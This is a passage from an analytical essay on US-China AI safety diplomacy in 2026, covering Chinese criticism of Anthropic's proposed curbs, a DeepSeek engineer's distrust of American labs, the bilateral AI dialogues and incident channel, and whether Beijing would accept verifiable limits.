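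The critics in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) mostly attacked Amodei's terms and motives. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. Xiao had argued only three months earlier that rivalry makes safety cooperation more necessary, so Amodei's proposal had put off one of the Chinese experts most likely to want a deal. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said companies profit from making AI sound dangerous but also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

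On 18 September Global Times added that the American companies calling for restraint were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. This is a fair reason to doubt their promises, but it doesn't show that they were insincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down without being willing to do so alone.

### Why Chinese engineers distrust the American laboratories

Chinese engineers were angry too. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run quickly on chips. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, even if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run.

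Liu wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. He compared Anthropic's control of such AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. Online comments overwhelmingly supported him, and several prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek did not endorse it or ask him to take it down.

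Zhang's explanation is that Chinese technologists used to think they shared ambitions and a practical business sense with their American counterparts. They are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. In Seoul that summer, Zhang told a Chinese man who works closely with AI researchers that Amodei sincerely wants democracies to dominate AI because he prefers democracy. The man found this almost too simple to believe. Analysts in Beijing tend to look for a commercial or anti-Chinese plot, and Zhang thinks they miss how sincere the Americans are.

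One popular post, its comments and a conversation at a conference can show a mood but not how widespread it is. The mood still matters, because engineers like Liu would have to carry out any slowdown and would be among the first to suspect the other side of cheating.

### What the official talks have produced

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The talks then stopped for two years.

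Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). By 1 June the People's Daily was attaching conditions to the talks, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, found few public details of the dialogue as the September summit approached, and warned that earlier talks had turned into airings of grievances.

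At the Washington summit, the two governments set a timetable for the dialogue and added a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue that would next meet "by November", and the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue that would meet "in November". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the difference in names is less important than it looks.

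The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel resembles what Xiao Qian asked for in June. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and it doesn't require anyone to develop AI more slowly. The announcements don't define an incident, so each side could decide for itself when to use the channel.

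Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Thorbecke writes that important AI safety talks were supposed to take place on the sidelines, and that China's official account gave the subject one line, which said the countries should communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He had also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which Thorbecke considers an extremely low bar.

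### Would Beijing accept limits?

**One view is that China would never slow down.** Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He wants narrow talks backed by maximum pressure through export controls. A good deal of evidence supports this view. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" even in its safety framework, and laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that the rules were already a burden. A serious limit would probably also require foreigners to check what Chinese computing centres were doing. So far Beijing has agreed to talk and to set up a channel, neither of which requires it to give up much.

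But the Chinese state has often restrained its own AI companies. It held up finished chatbots for about six months in 2023, and in October 2026 it had new export controls on AI. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who led one of the draft AI laws, would go further. In an essay summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, he proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers don't even agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law. His proposal would also leave the decision to Beijing, which is much easier for a government to accept than a limit agreed with a rival.

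**China might accept mutual limits that it could check.** At the Shanghai conference, several people told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Speakers also pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common rules while remaining enemies. Chinese participants doubted that the United States would keep its word, but checks could address that. Liu Shengyu races because everyone else does, which suggests that a limit could work if it visibly bound everyone.

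This evidence is limited because conference guests don't decide Chinese policy, and a standard for testing models doesn't restrict building them. Graylin himself expects proposals about loss of control to get little support in Beijing. He thinks joint work against criminals who use AI for hacking or biological and chemical attacks has better prospects.

**China's willingness to slow down may depend on who is ahead.** Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing sees an obvious question about what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's computing power. A country that is behind has good reason to care what form a limit takes. Suppose China trails by six months, which is within the range British testers measured for hacking ability in mid-2026, and both sides keep their promises.

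| Limit | Likely effect on a six-month gap |
|---|---|
| American laboratories alone pause for six months | China catches up |
| Both countries pause for a year | The gap stays the same |
| Both stop at the same level of ability | The gap closes when China reaches that level |
| Both slow down and the United States restricts China's chips | The gap probably grows |

Amodei's September essay combined a slowdown with chip restrictions, which is the worst of these options for China. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, which is a short unilateral pause. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which is closer to a shared ceiling. If China's position depends mainly on being behind, Beijing should find a shared ceiling more attractive than anything in Amodei's essay.

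Being ahead doesn't make a government eager for limits either, as Trump's remarks show. Chinese leaders may also care less about a gap of a few months than this argument assumes. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the report by Graylin and colleagues, argues that Xi's strategy is to spread AI widely, and that he thereby implicitly rejects the idea that such a lead is decisive.

The September dispute fits the second and third cases better than the first, because the Chinese critics objected mainly to a slowdown that would leave China further behind. But it doesn't rule out the first, since a government that opposed every limit would also start by attacking the least fair one. An offer to ease chip controls in return for safety commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment calls "chips for safety", would be more revealing if the commitments included inspections. But Beijing could take the chips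 and then obstruct the inspectors. Graylin suggests a smaller trial, in which the United States would remove a few non-sensitive Chinese firms from its restriction lists and could put them back if China didn't meet certain conditions.
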